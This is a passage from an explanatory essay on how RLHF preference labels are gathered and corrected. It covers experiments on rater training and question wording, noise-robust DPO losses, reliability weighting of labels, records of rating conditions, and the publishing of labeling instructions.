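| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Better |
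| Reworded question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not clearly | Better |
| Reworded question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not clearly | Better |
| Reworded question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not clearly | Mixed |

For the last column, the researchers trained reward functions on subsets of the labels and checked how often the best strategy under each function scored close to the maximum in the real game. They judged these results by comparing curves, without a statistical test.

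Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told participants to use them. This method is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward function and so not need raters.

Training is more practical, but it is tiring. People who learned to calculate regret and then learned a new game did not follow the rule more closely than the control group. They also reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned the easier partial-return rule. Fatigue may not fully explain this, since the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well and left little room for improvement.

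The training-based methods led to better reward functions in three of the four cases in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' table, although they write in their conclusion that all of them did. They attribute the failure in the fourth case to the difficulty of inferring rewards from partial returns. If they are right, raters can follow a rule faithfully and still produce labels that the algorithm can't use well.

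### What rewording the question achieved

The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the use of partial return, and they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the use of regret. Only the question about outcomes produced a statistically significant shift, and it was small.

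The researchers then added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge paths by change in expected return. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted them toward judging by regret. A developer who rewords a question therefore has to test how the new wording affects answers, because its apparent meaning doesn't reliably predict the effect.

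The evidence is also weaker than the significance tests suggest. The tests compare individual labels, but one person's labels tend to resemble one another. If nine people each give 50 labels, and the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.05, the 450 labels carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. The small effects of wording could easily come from a few unusual participants.

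### Whether this steers the answers

One objection to training raters to answer in a certain way is that it replaces their views with the developer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people value, only "how humans use this reward function to generate preferences". The same person might say that winning the lottery is better than losing and that buying a ticket is a bad decision. Both answers reflect the same values, and a developer can reasonably specify which question a rater should answer.

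The reply is convincing for the game, because the researchers had told everyone what a coin and a destination were worth. It is less convincing for a rater comparing two AI responses about forgiving an unfaithful partner, because nobody has told her what each consideration is worth. If she forms her preference while answering, the training may help determine what she values as well as how she expresses it.

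Training that steers raters' judgments is more acceptable for raters who apply company policy than for those who represent the public. Developers could check for steering by showing trained and untrained raters how the finished system behaves and asking whether they endorse it. If training changed only how people express their values, the two groups should give similar answers.

The experiments may also matter less for ordinary chatbot feedback than for AI agents. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the three rules differ mainly when a system makes a series of decisions, and most feedback on language models concerns a single response. But a rater who reviews an agent's work over many steps has to decide whether to judge the result or the decisions that led to it.

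### Losses that correct for random flips

Developers can also leave the labeling alone and change the training. If a known fraction s of labels is flipped at random, the true share for response A follows from the observed share q:

true share = (q − s) / (1 − 2s)

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds the same idea into the loss function:

corrected loss = [(1 − s) × loss(label as recorded) − s × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2s)

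This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over many random flips. If 10% of labels are flipped and 68.4% of the resulting labels favor A, the correction recovers the original 73%.

The correction fails when the errors all point the same way. In an earlier example, a context moved every margin by 0.5 toward B, and A's share fell from 60% to 47.6%. If the developer assumes that random flips affected 16.3% of the labels, the corrected share is 46.4%, which is further from the true 60%. The formula moves every share away from 50% and never across it, so it can't restore A's lead.

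Counterbalancing, or showing each order half the time, can turn some one-sided errors into random ones. Suppose 40% of raters truly prefer A, and raters who prefer the right-hand response pick the left-hand one by mistake 30% of the time. A gets 58% of the labels and wins if it is always on the left, but gets only 28% if it is always on the right. With counterbalancing it gets 43%, the same as if 15% of labels had been flipped at random, so the formula for random errors recovers the true 40%.

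*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves a general version of this equivalence, assuming error rates that are the same for every pair and below one half. The developer has to vary the order while collecting the labels, because swapping the recorded order afterward would also swap the label and leave A at 58%.

### Losses that look for errors in particular labels

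Newer methods drop the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each pair's label was flipped from features such as the responses' lengths. They tested the method on labels they had flipped themselves, using a simulated process that made some labels much more likely to flip than others.

With 40% of labels flipped in one dataset, a small model trained with the method ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 62.0% for the best alternative. But the flips followed a regular pattern based on features of the pairs, which makes them easier to find than most human errors. Without added flips, the method's accuracy on that dataset was 99.6%, against 99.2% for the best alternative. On another dataset, it was more accurate than the alternatives (73.1% against 70.8% at best), but the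 trained model's responses won no more often.

The method also can't represent a bias toward long responses. Xu and colleagues use the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differ, but not which one is longer. The estimated chance of an error is therefore the same whether the rater chose the longer response or the shorter one, whereas a bias toward length would make errors more likely only when the rater chose the longer one.

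Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every label its own weight w between 0 and 1. If the model thinks the recorded choice has probability p, then

probability of the label = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

A weight of 1 means full trust in the label, 0.5 means the label carries no information, and 0 means the model treats the label as reversed. Training starts with ordinary DPO and then lowers the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts. In tests, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

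Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per pair. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knew the true margin d would misjudge whether it was flipped with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). This probability is 5% for a margin of 3.0 and 27% for a margin of 1.0. Labels are therefore hardest to correct for close pairs, which are also the pairs a small influence can most easily reverse.

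A bias that most raters share causes a further problem, because the first round of training treats the labels as correct. If raters tend to favor long responses, the model will too, and the labels it contradicts most strongly will often come from raters who preferred a much shorter response. The method could then discount or reverse some of the better labels. Goodness of fit can't rule this out, because reversing every label and replacing each weight w with 1 − w fits equally well. Luo and colleagues choose between the two fits by starting from the labels as given, and their guarantee requires that this start points in the right direction.

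### What records of the conditions would allow

A developer who knows the conditions behind each label can estimate their effects directly. For length, one possible model is

P(A preferred to B, in context c) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + b(c) × (length of A − length of B))

Here b(c) is the strength of the pull toward longer responses in context c. If some raters worked under a deadline and others did not, the labels show how much stronger the pull was under the deadline. They can't show which context is free of bias, so the developer has to choose a reference context, such as rating without a deadline, and set b to zero there.

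Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a more flexible model in which each response has a separate score for every state a rater might be in. The model could capture a distressed rater's preference for sympathetic responses, but it would need many more labels, and developers can't observe raters' states directly.

The necessary records are often missing. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the rater, but usually leave out workload, breaks and the items a rater saw earlier. Timestamps and rater identities together would show the order in which someone labeled the items in a dataset, but not whether that person had spent the morning reviewing violent content for another project.

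Even complete records can be misleading if the conditions were not assigned at random. For example, raters may spend longer on hard pairs, so the difference between slow and fast labels partly reflects the difference between hard and easy pairs. Randomly assigning a deadline to some labels would avoid this. In the tax example, a record of who had a deadline would let the developer train only on labels from raters without one, and the careful answer would rank first.

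### Publishing the questions

Outsiders can't check any of these choices unless developers publish how they collected the labels. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is a form of survey research, because it gathers opinions, and also of content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. They examined OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onward, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. They concluded that current disclosure is insufficient and that RLHF falls short of survey standards in how it defines what it is measuring and whose views it represents.

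Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a short sample from a company that supplies raters, tells them to rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". A rater who follows this could put a confident tax answer above a more accurate one because it seems more helpful. Readers can debate that priority only because the instructions are public. A useful disclosure would also include the screen layout, the rule for ordering responses, time limits, pay and any AI suggestions, since written instructions cover only part of the conditions under which raters judge.

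Repeating every label would be too expensive, since Lambert puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a small subset of repeated items or a few targeted checks can already be informative. They add that nobody yet knows the minimum needed to improve the data meaningfully.

The numbers support their answer, especially for large projects. The roughly 7,000 labels needed to detect a three-point difference between two wordings are 7% of a 100,000-label project but only 0.7% of a million-label one. If both wordings are acceptable, the developer can also train on those labels, so only the repeated items add to the cost.
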